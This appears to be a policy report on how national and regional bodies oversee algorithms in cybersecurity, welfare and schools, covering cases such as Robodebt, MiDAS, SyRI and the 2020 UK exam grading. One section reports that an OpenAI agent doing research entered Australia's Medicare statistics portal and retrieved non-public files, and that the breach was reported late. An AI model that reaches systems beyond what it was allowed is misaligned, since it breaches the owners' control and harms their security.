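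In March 2025, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency cut $10 million from MS-ISAC's funding. This was about half of its budget, which implies a full budget of about $20 million, or little more than $1,000 a year for each public body. The remaining federal money ended that September. MS-ISAC now charges for membership, and 16 states have paid for memberships that cover every level of government within their borders. In other states, a small town has to decide whether it can afford the dues. If it drops out, it stops receiving warnings, and the other members may never hear about attacks on it.

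Federal grants for state and local cybersecurity lapsed at about the same time. The programme had provided roughly $300 million a year and required states to spend 80% of it on services for local governments. *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that the programme expired in September 2025 and that a House bill to extend it to 2033 stalled in the Senate. *States to Congress* (StateTech, 2026) reports that technology leaders from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking Congress in November 2026 to renew it.

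Governments with leftover grant money could not spend it freely on MS-ISAC. In July 2026 FEMA, which administers the grants, said they could pay for individual security services but not for membership fees that bundle several together (SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026)). FEMA also stopped requiring recipients to complete a nationwide security self-assessment, which had let states and towns compare themselves with others. CIS, MS-ISAC's parent organisation, has since announced that the grants can pay for membership after all (*Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*). A bill from Senator Mark Warner would restore MS-ISAC's own federal funding (GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026)).

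Companies' legal protection for sharing information about threats could also lapse, because it depends on a temporary measure that expires on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). If it does, a company that supplies several states may be slower to tell one state about an attack it has seen in another.

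These cuts show a weakness in relying on the centre for a service every region needs. When the federal government withdrew, the states kept all their responsibilities and had little time to replace its help. Restored funding may not repair the damage quickly. Before the November 2026 elections, some officials said that renewed federal help had come too late and that staffing cuts had weakened their working relationships (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep*).

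### What the EU's security floor leaves out

The European Union's NIS2 directive set common minimum security requirements in 2022. The organisations it covers must manage their security risks and report serious incidents to a national authority or response team. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about an incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month.

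NIS2 covers central government and regional bodies that provide services whose failure would cause serious disruption. Each member state decides whether to include local government and educational institutions. The directive's minimum requirements therefore apply to a national benefits agency but may not apply to a town's welfare office or a school. Member states also don't have to cover courts, because the directive's definition of public administration excludes the judiciary.

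Members have made different choices about local government:

- **Sweden** covers all municipalities and regions, as well as universities that award degrees.
- **Italy** covers regional capitals and municipalities with more than 100,000 residents.
- **Germany** left municipalities out of its federal law. A joint council of the federation and the Länder had recommended in 2023 that the Länder not extend the rules to local government or education.

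Italy's threshold spares small towns obligations they might struggle to meet, but these towns are also the least likely to have a security specialist. Germany's choice is easier to defend if the Länder protect their municipalities in other ways. In October 2023, an attack on one municipal IT company in North Rhine-Westphalia disrupted services in more than 70 municipalities that relied on it, some for months.

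### PowerSchool and its thousands of districts

American school districts have the same problem on a larger scale. PowerSchool, a California company, supplies software that stores pupils' records. AI tutors and grading tools often need the same kind of data, though the software is not itself an AI system. In December 2024 an intruder used a stolen login to copy records from districts across the United States and Canada. The records included names and addresses and, in some places, medical notes and Social Security numbers. The intruder claimed to have data on 62 million pupils and 9.5 million teachers from 6,505 districts, according to the news site BleepingComputer.

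Thousands of elected school boards had each signed their own contract or joined a state one, but they all depended on one company's security. A district could therefore lose its records even if its own defences were excellent.

PowerSchool discovered the breach on 28 December 2024 and told its customers on 7 January 2025. Each district then had to work out which of its records the intruder had taken and what to tell families. PowerSchool paid a ransom in return for a promise that the intruder would delete the data. In May 2025, someone used the same data to try to extort individual districts. A Massachusetts student pleaded guilty to the attack and received a four-year prison sentence.

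The privacy commissioners of Ontario and Alberta investigated both PowerSchool and the Canadian school boards. In November 2025 they reported that many boards' contracts lacked adequate privacy and security terms, and that boards had not properly monitored the company's safeguards. Under both provinces' laws, a board remains responsible for its pupils' data even when a company holds it. This rule is sensible, but small boards have little bargaining power. A province or state that negotiated for all its boards could demand that the provider store each district's data separately, so that one stolen login could not open thousands of databases.

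### When every region makes the same mistake

Regions can fail together without any attack. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. If 20 regions use one faulty benefit score, it will wrongly flag the same kinds of people in all of them. No region will look unusual compared with its neighbours, so the fault may be harder to notice.

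A shared algorithm can make decisions worse even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm uses either its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking from an algorithm available to both. The firms then choose in random order, each hiring the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the shared ranking, the second firm gets the next candidate on it, whereas a separate ranking might have identified a good candidate whom the shared one underrated. Under fairly general conditions, there is always a shared ranking accurate enough that each firm prefers it whatever the other does, even though the two would hire better people on average if neither used it.

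Benefits agencies do not compete for claimants, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. It is a better fit for selective schools that choose from the same applicants. With benefits agencies, the greater concern is that the same person may be rejected by all of them.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures shared failures by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected from chance. For example, if three systems each wrongly reject 10% of people, chance alone would lead all three to wrongly reject the same 0.1%. If all three wrongly reject 0.5%, the measure is 5. In the paper's experiments, systems trained on the same data generally scored higher than systems trained on separate samples, although their ordinary error rates were almost identical. An audit that checked only accuracy would have missed the difference.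 Building systems on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, and in one set of image tests it made shared failures less common.

The effect also appears in real decisions. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers, all of which used screening algorithms from one company, pymetrics. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms rejected 4% every time, more than chance would predict. Yet in a simulation, every applicant passed at least one of the company's models.

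A national audit of a benefit score could miss discrimination in one region unless it reported each region's results. The pymetrics study found a similar problem in hiring. When the researchers pooled all applications, no racial group's pass rate fell below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, a threshold commonly used in the United States to flag possible discrimination. When they examined each position separately, about 11% of positions with enough data showed a gap that large for Black applicants.

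Buying models from different companies may help less than expected. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them.

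Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen independently, the figure would have been about 0.3%.

Adding forecasters helps less when they tend to make the same errors. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is *r*, together they are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, so those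 three models were equivalent to about 1.2. These figures are only a warning, because the models were older and forecasting world events is very different from scoring benefit claims. Still, an authority that wants independent systems should test whether they make different mistakes, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends, instead of counting suppliers.

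In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) dispute the case against monoculture. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether employers use one algorithm or many. They also argue that bias is easier to find and remove when every result comes from a single algorithm. In their simulations, one system that averaged many independent estimates chose better candidates than separate systems did, though building it might cost too much.

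Hedden and Raghavan's first point is strong for school places, which are limited, but weaker for benefits, which everyone who meets the conditions should receive. They accept that a shared algorithm can exclude more people when a fixed score decides the outcome. A regional benefits agency that stops payments above a certain risk score uses this kind of rule. A claimant whose score is wrongly high gains nothing by moving to another region with the same score and threshold. A person who reads the file can judge the case independently, but only if the score does not sway them.

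### The Medicare breach and 83 days without a warning

An organisation that knows about a problem has to tell the people who can act on it. In June 2026, this reporting failed badly in Australia, in a system the national government ran itself.

An internal OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

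Documents released in parliament show where the time went. The dates below, in Australian time, come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
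| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |

OpenAI knew about the incident for about four weeks before it told anyone in the Australian government. It then emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The news took nine days from that email to reach the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish investigating first and should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Albanese said the company took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

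Services Australia, a central agency with a security team on duty day and night, has still been slow to report data breaches. Auditors found that it notified the national privacy regulator of 165 breaches between 2018–19 and 2024–25, and that it reported 117 of them 50 or more days after learning of them (iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*). Regional oversight could add another step, because a school that discovered a breach might have to tell its state, which would then tell the national government.

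Responsibility was also unclear. OpenAI was neither the provider nor the deployer of the Medicare portal, so rules that bind only those two would not have required it to report anything. Australia's data breach law applies to organisations that hold the personal information at risk, so it does not fit this case either. NIS2's 24-hour limit would have helped little, because it starts when the attacked organisation learns of the incident, and Services Australia did not know. The Australian government has set up a taskforce and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. That law could require any company whose AI system enters someone else's computers to tell the owner and a national contact point immediately. The contact point could warn other regions while the owner decided whether to shut down its system and what to tell the public.

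If OpenAI had been subject to a 24-hour reporting limit, Services Australia would have heard by 13 August, four weeks earlier than it did. The limit would not have changed the first 54 days, because nobody had yet noticed what the agent had done.

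## What do failures of welfare algorithms show about the level of oversight?

Courts, auditors and journalists have examined a few failed welfare systems closely enough to show who noticed each fault and who could stop it. Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, two of the largest failures, were national. The US state of Michigan ran a third system, MiDAS. A fourth, the Dutch risk-scoring system SyRI, belonged to a national ministry but also served local authorities. Amsterdam's Smart Check is a contrast, because the city tried it on real applications and then dropped it.

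### How Robodebt created false debts

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used tax records to look for benefit overpayments. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records covered longer periods. The system spread the recorded income evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. The government issued a debt to anyone who could not explain the difference.

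This method fails when earnings change during the year. Deanna Amato, who later took the government to court, worked full-time for the first six months of a tax year and then claimed a student benefit. The amounts below are invented but follow the same pattern.

1. A woman earns $1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or $20,800 in total, and claims no benefit.
2. She then studies for 13 fortnights, earns nothing and receives the full benefit of $440 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $400 a fortnight, so she is entitled to all of it.
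3. The system spreads the $20,800 over all 26 fortnights, which gives $800 in each.
4. Someone earning $800 would be entitled to only $240. The system therefore calculates that she received $200 too much in each of 13 fortnights and owes $2,600.

She actually owes nothing. Few people had earnings steady enough for averaging to work. An expert analysed official data for the royal commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, and reported the results on Austaxpolicy. Among people with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and around 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over a whole tax year.

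Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Some people took their own lives.

In late 2014, government lawyers advised officials that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely stated that income would be assessed the same way as before. Once the scheme was running, the tribunal that hears benefit appeals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but each decision helped only the person who had appealed. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the government did not take the cases to a higher court, which could have settled the law for everyone.

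The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about national agencies, also examined the scheme. The royal commission found that deception involving the Department of Social Services shaped the resulting report. This national oversight depended on information from the officials it was supposed to check.

In November 2019, Amato's test case forced the government to stop raising debts from averaged income alone. That month, with both sides' agreement, the Federal Court made orders that such averaging could not establish a debt. The government later cancelled the debts and paid about $112 million to settle a class action.

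The royal commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants had not seen. The claimants used them to allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. In June 2026, the court approved a second settlement worth up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people have registered for it, and the affair has cost the government more than $2.4 billion, according to The New Daily (2026). The last individual payments should arrive by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

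The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that the government consider a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also recommends publishing important tribunal rulings and the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and requiring agencies to help the Ombudsman. These changes would strengthen independent checks at the national level without involving the states, which do not run Australia's main benefits.

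A later Australian case shows why this is still needed. An automated system penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations. In April 2022 a legal change gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a payment in certain cases, but the system kept cancelling payments as before. The department stopped these cancellations in July 2024. This time the Ombudsman explained the fault publicly, but only in August 2025, when it reported that 964 people had lost payments unlawfully. Testing the software against its original specification would have missed the problem, because the law had changed.

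### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system decide that people had committed fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared claims with other records and sent questions to people whose records did not match. If claimants failed to answer in time, the system could find them guilty of fraud without anyone at the agency reading their file. The agency then stopped benefits, took money from wages and tax refunds, and added heavy penalties.

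MiDAS, Michigan's automated unemployment claims system, accused about 40,000 people of fraud, most of them wrongly. The well-known 93% error rate applies only to findings that no person had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The system also searched back up to six years, so some of the affected claims dated from 2007. The state auditor separately found that fraud was upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The auditor also found that the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations, which left many unable to appeal on time.

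Four claimants sued the companies behind MiDAS, alleging that it also spread earnings evenly, in this case over a quarter. The companies settled for $180,000. If the allegation was right, a state agency and a national agency in different countries made much the same arithmetical mistake.

Michigan had a strong financial motive for automating. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 and that the state auditor had criticised it for missing overpayments. Lawyers for the accused discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the fraud findings. After public criticism, the agency changed its procedures in 2015.

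The courts mostly dealt with the consequences. A lawsuit involving the auto workers' union ended in 2017 with an agreement to give claimants notice of any accusation and time to respond. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed people to claim damages from the state for violating their rights under its constitution. A $20 million settlement followed, and a judge approved it in January 2024. It covered only people whose money the agency had seized on or after 9 March 2015. Carr puts their number at about 3,000. The state had already refunded money to others.

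The federal government oversees unemployment insurance and helps pay for its administration, but there is little sign that it detected the fault. In October 2015, after Michigan had stopped its automated findings, the US Department of Labor told all states they must independently verify the results of computer matches before acting on them. This gave claimants in other states some protection from the same mistake, but it did not make federal oversight effective in Michigan. A later state audit of pandemic benefits found that the agency had repeatedly been slow to fix problems the Department of Labor raised, according to WDET's *Michigan Unemployment Agency Overpays $3.9 Billion in Improper Benefits, Audit Says*.

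### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud. It cut off their benefits and demanded repayment, which put many families deep in debt. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) describes how a risk model helped choose which parents officials would examine and counted dual nationality as a risk factor.

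Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch model learned from past cases, but it did not determine the size of the debts. Their size came from a strict reading of the law, under which a parent could lose an entire year's benefit over a small mistake. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019. A fairer model would have changed which parents officials examined, but the demands would have been just as harsh.

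The broadcaster RTL exposed the scandal in 2018. Two years later, a parliamentary committee concluded that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had all played a part, according to Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The government resigned in January 2021. For years, every national institution that might have stopped the tax authority had accepted or supported its actions.

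The number of victims is disputed. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for redress and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of those recognised were not victims. The government had compensated them because they said they never got a letter warning that their benefit would stop, but records showed that many had received one.

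NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that government auditors confirmed the letter records were accurate. The ministry replied that it could not know how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file. Officials had chosen to believe parents after the state had refused to for years. That choice was understandable, but 43,753 is now a more reliable count of the people compensated than of the people harmed.

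### SyRI and the missing outside check

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) let the Dutch social affairs minister combine records on matters such as work, tax, housing and benefits. Municipalities and national agencies could jointly ask the minister to run it on a particular area. A risk model gave points for suspicious patterns, such as two people who claimed to live apart but seemed to share a home. People who scored above a threshold might face an investigation. The court that later examined SyRI accepted that it did not use deep learning, a form of machine learning, at the time.

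Nobody independent reviewed the whole combination of data in advance, even though the system had both local and national participants. Each participant judged only whether its own data were necessary. A national steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members came from bodies that wanted to catch fraud.

Civil rights groups and a trade union federation challenged the law behind SyRI. In February 2020, The Hague District Court held that the law violated the right to private life and had no binding effect (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The ministry had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so the judges could not tell whether the model discriminated. This especially worried them because the government had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it considered problem areas.

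The ruling does not establish how many people SyRI wrongly flagged, if any. Most people had no way of knowing that SyRI had processed their data, and the court declared the claims of the two individuals in the case inadmissible. The ruling came about because organisations could sue on behalf of others. The ruling also shows that a standard agreed above the national level, here the European Convention on Human Rights, can restrain a national government if independent judges apply it.

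### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to choose which welfare applications needed investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more applications with errors. The model used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and past benefits, and left out nationality, age and gender. The city chose a type of model that let staff see how each characteristic affected the score. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations.

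The city first tested the model for bias in May 2022. Among applicants who did not need investigating, the model was nearly twice as likely to flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

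The developers tried to fix the model by giving less weight in training to past cases in which people with a non-Western nationality had made significant errors, and more weight to those involving people with a Western nationality. In the next test, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. The model also appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The live pilot in 2023 produced different results. The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model while a person also reviewed them. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. Bias returned, but this time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. One possible reason is that the model was trained on people investigators had already singled out, who may have differed from ordinary applicants.

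In November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot. The project manager had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by Deloitte.

Deloitte and the city's data protection advisers had approved the project before the pilot. A council representing welfare recipients had opposed it since 2022, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Amsterdam's elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. The trial was therefore better as a test of the model than as an example of democratic control.

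The city went back to having caseworkers choose which applications to investigate, a method that its own test had found biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's online Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes the model as better than staff at making these choices. Another city that relied on the entry would miss the trial's main result.

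### Who caught each failure?

| System | Who ran it | People affected | How long it ran | Who exposed the problem | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | National government | About 433,000 | Over 4 years | Claimants, their lawyers, the tribunal and the press | The government, facing a test case |
| MiDAS | State agency | About 40,000 accused | Nearly 2 years | Claimants and their lawyers | The agency, after public criticism |
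| Dutch childcare benefits | National tax authority | 43,753 compensated; number disputed | Over 10 years | Parents, journalists and members of parliament | The national government, under political pressure |
| SyRI | National ministry, for national and local bodies | Unknown | About 6 years under its own law | Civil rights groups | A national court |
| Smart Check | City | Nearly 1,600 applications scored | A few months | The city's own pilot | A city official |

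These cases are well known mainly because something went wrong, so they cannot show whether national or regional systems fail more often. Suppose a country has ten national systems and 200 regional ones, and a tenth of each fail. If journalists discover every national failure but only one in 20 regional failures, the public will know of one national failure and one regional failure. National systems would then appear to fail at 20 times the rate of regional ones, although the true rates are the same.

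The cases show how far one error can reach. Robodebt affected about 17 in every 1,000 Australians, and MiDAS affected about 4 in every 1,000 Michigan residents. These rates differ much less than the raw totals do. Michigan's error stayed within one state, but regional boundaries don't contain an error when several regions buy the same faulty product.

None of the four failures seems to have ended because another level of government stepped in. Australian states had no role in Robodebt, and municipalities were among the bodies that asked for SyRI. The US Department of Labor had a supervisory role in Michigan, but its warning came too late. Federated oversight is therefore unlikely to catch errors unless the second level of government has access to case records and a reason to look at them.

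Oversight bodies at the same level of government as the agency sometimes did better. The Hague court struck down a national law, and Michigan's auditor documented what a Michigan agency had done. Their independence from the agency mattered more than their level of government. They also needed enough power to correct errors across a whole program. The tribunal that reviewed Robodebt cases understood the error but could correct only one debt at a time.

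Amsterdam is the only case in the table in which the body running the system measured the problem before full use. That does not prove that cities are more careful. Amsterdam and Leiden had previously used a scorecard that treated gender, parenthood and neighbourhood as signs of risk, and Rotterdam suspended a welfare model that the investigative group Lighthouse Reports found biased against women, parents and non-native Dutch speakers. Amsterdam's officials also knew from the national scandal how badly such a system could fail.

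Oversight limited to machine learning would have missed some of the worst harm. Robodebt and MiDAS mainly applied rules that people had written, and SyRI's points system appears to have done the same. The recitals of the EU's AI Act exclude systems that only carry out such rules, so a copy of Robodebt might fall outside the Act. A benefits agency needs the same safeguards for a simple formula as for a complex model if either can take away someone's income.

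### What American federal money rewards

Federal money for state welfare programmes comes with conditions, some of which affect software. For Medicaid, the federal government normally covers 90% of the cost of building an eligibility system and 75% of the cost of running it. States submit their plans for approval, and the systems must meet standards on matters such as security and accurate processing. The conditions do not require a public test of how often the software wrongly refuses people.

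Federal law has long required states to use civil servants hired on merit to decide whether a household is eligible for food aid. In January 2024, the Department of Agriculture told states to notify it of advanced automation and reminded them of the limits on replacing these staff. That April, it and the health department advised states on managing the risks of AI in benefits. They did so under an order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

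Congress has since given states a much stronger financial reason to automate. Under the budget law of July 2025, states with high food-aid error rates will have to pay a share of benefit costs. That share rises from 5% to 10% at an error rate of 8%, and to 15% at an error rate of 10%. A state that pays out $2 billion a year in benefits would owe $100 million at an error rate of 7.9% and $200 million at 8.1%. The error rate is estimated from a sample of cases, so a state near a threshold could cross it by chance.

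The law also raised states' share of administrative costs from 50% to 75% in October 2026. States thus have more reason to reduce errors but less federal money for caseworkers. Software that catches mistakes before payment could help both states and claimants, because the error rate counts underpayments as well as overpayments.

However, the rate leaves out people whom a state wrongly refuses or removes from the programme. Federal officials separately measure those mistakes, which do not affect the new charge. Suppose a model flags 1,000 difficult cases and the agency closes them all, including 600 households that were eligible. Those households would lose their food aid, but the payment error rate could fall because the difficult cases are gone. Congress could remove this incentive by including wrongful refusals in the charge.

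States and the federal government are also fighting over who may hold the data. In May 2025 the Department of Agriculture demanded personal records, including Social Security numbers, of people who had applied for or received food aid since January 2020. The department wanted to use the records to look for fraud and duplicate payments. More than 20 states sued, arguing that the demand was unlawful and that officials might use the records for immigration enforcement. In October 2025 a federal judge in California temporarily barred the department from cutting those states' funding for refusing to hand over the records.

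The department's argument about duplicate claims is reasonable, since no state can tell on its own that someone is also claiming in another state. But a mismatch between records does not prove fraud, as the cases in Australia and Michigan showed, and a national database would let one bad matching rule affect claimants in every state.

States can find duplicates without such a database. The National Accuracy Clearinghouse, which a 2022 federal rule requires all states to join by October 2027, compares coded versions of their food-aid records and alerts the states involved when it finds a match. A state must then check the match for itself and give the household a chance to respond before it reduces or stops the benefit.

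## Who should oversee AI in schools?

In August 2020, all four education systems in the United Kingdom issued grades that statistical models had helped to calculate, then withdrew them within two weeks. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own schools under devolution, while the UK government runs England's. Each government had cancelled exams after the pandemic closed schools in March. The models used ordinary statistics, but like many AI grading tools, they predicted a pupil's grade from data about other pupils.

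### How England's model set a grade

Ofqual, England's exam regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would probably have achieved in each subject and to rank the pupils. It expected the grades to be generous, and they were. In A levels, the exams most English pupils take before university, 13.9% of the teachers' grades were A*, the highest grade, compared with 7.7% of actual results in 2019. Some schools were also more generous than others, so accepting every teacher's grade would have penalised pupils with cautious teachers.

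The model therefore used mainly a school's past results to predict how many of each grade it should get, then assigned those grades to pupils in the order their teachers had ranked them. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) illustrates this with a school with 35 pupils in one A-level subject.

1. Over the previous three years, 38 of the school's 89 pupils in the subject, or 42.7%, got a B or better.
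2. This year's pupils did better in their exams at 16 than earlier groups had. National patterns suggest that the share getting at least a B should rise by 5.4 percentage points.
3. Those earlier results are available for only 31 of the 35 pupils, so the model applies 89% of the rise, or 4.8 points.
4. The predicted share is 47.5%, which comes to 17 pupils.
5. The top 17 in the ranking get a B or better. The 18th gets a C, even if the teachers had predicted a B.

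The model failed the pupil ranked last because a few of the school's earlier pupils had failed. A final step adjusted the grade boundaries to fit national predictions.

Teachers' own grades counted only in groups too small for reliable statistics, roughly those with fewer than 15 pupils. These grades were usually generous, so small classes benefited. The share of grades at A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points in independent schools but by only 0.3 points in sixth-form and further education colleges, which often teach large groups.

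England's model lowered 39.1% of the A-level grades that teachers had assigned, or about 281,000 of 718,276. Most of those fell by one grade, but about 25,000 fell by two or more. Results were still better overall than in 2019.

Ofqual had tested the model on 2019 data and found that in 51 of 55 A-level subjects it came within one grade for more than 90% of pupils. That is a lenient standard, because a pupil can lose a university place over one grade. Ofqual also found no evidence that the process had introduced bias, but it compared group averages, which would not reveal an able pupil whose grade was lowered because of the results of pupils at the same school years earlier.

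### Four experiments or four copies of one mistake?

Scotland's exam authority began with the teachers' grades and changed them only where a school's results in a subject fell outside the range expected from its past results. It still lowered about 125,000 grades, roughly a quarter of the total. In Highers, the main Scottish exams for university entry, the changes lowered the pass rate from the teachers' estimates by 15.2 percentage points for pupils from the most deprived areas and 6.9 points for those from the least deprived.

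Scotland published its results on 4 August and restored the teachers' grades on 11 August, two days before results were due in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. England responded by promising that pupils could appeal using their marks in mock exams. Wales promised that no A-level grade would be lower than the pupil's grade in the AS exams, usually taken a year earlier. All three kept their models at first but backed down on 17 August, four days after publishing their A-level results. England then gave each pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

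The four governments were legally free to experiment, but *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, a review by the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, describes their approaches as similar in concept. All four combined teachers' judgements with data on earlier results, and none commanded public confidence.

Some of this similarity made sense because universities across the UK admit pupils from all four systems. A government that let its grades rise sharply could give its own pupils an advantage over the others. For the same reason, the other governments found Scotland's reversal hard to ignore. Kippin and Cairney (2022), in *The COVID-19 exams fiasco across the UK*, point out that within a week of the results, the governments came to depend on a policy they had rejected in the spring.

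No government tried a substantially different approach for comparison. Researchers writing in Schools Week reported that head teachers thought they could have held socially distanced exams in their nearly empty schools. If one government had done this, the others would have learned more from it than they did from a fourth statistical model. The four governments therefore made largely the same mistake in their 2020 grading, although Scotland's earlier timetable gave the others a warning.

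According to *COVID-19 and the second exams fiasco across the UK*, all four UK governments first planned to hold exams in 2021, then cancelled them and, having learned from the previous year, avoided using an algorithm to adjust teachers' grades. Scotland and Wales cancelled between October and December 2020, while England and Northern Ireland waited until January 2021.

One shared review before August 2020 could have helped all four grading systems. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that the regulators had done little human checking of individual results before publication and had relied on appeals to deal with problems. It considered the resulting complaints predictable. A few statisticians could have found the pupils whose grades had fallen furthest in any of the four systems, without deciding how each system should award grades.

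### Australia's shared principles and separate chatbots

Australian states initially disagreed about whether to allow generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that write text or create images) in public schools. Most of them blocked ChatGPT there in early 2023. South Australia did not, and that year began testing its own chatbot, EdChat, in eight secondary schools.

In October 2023, Australia's federal, state and territory education ministers agreed on a national framework for generative AI in schools. Its principles cover areas including teaching, fairness, accountability and privacy. Under the framework, schools should use only tools that avoid unnecessary data collection and "prohibit the sale of student data" (quoted in the Australian Department of Education's *AI framework for schools released*). The states and the non-government school sectors began implementing it in their own systems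 in early 2024.

The framework has no penalties, but ministers agreed to review it every year. They endorsed the 2024 review in June 2025, according to the Australian Department of Education's *2024 Review of the Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools*. This review process is slow for a technology that changes every few months, though much faster than passing a law in eight states and territories. When the framework came into effect, the IEU, a union for staff in non-government schools, was already asking for the review to address teachers' workload and the commercial influence of AI companies.

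New South Wales, one of the states that had blocked ChatGPT, started testing a chatbot called NSWEduChat in 2024. It is designed to guide pupils with questions instead of writing their answers. The state opened it to all public school pupils from Year 5 up in late 2025.

Two states have built similar tools under the same principles. This duplicates some engineering, but it lets each state control its pupils' data and fit the tool to its own curriculum. It could also serve as an experiment if both states used the same measure of what pupils learned, which the national framework does not require.

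### Germany's shared chatbot

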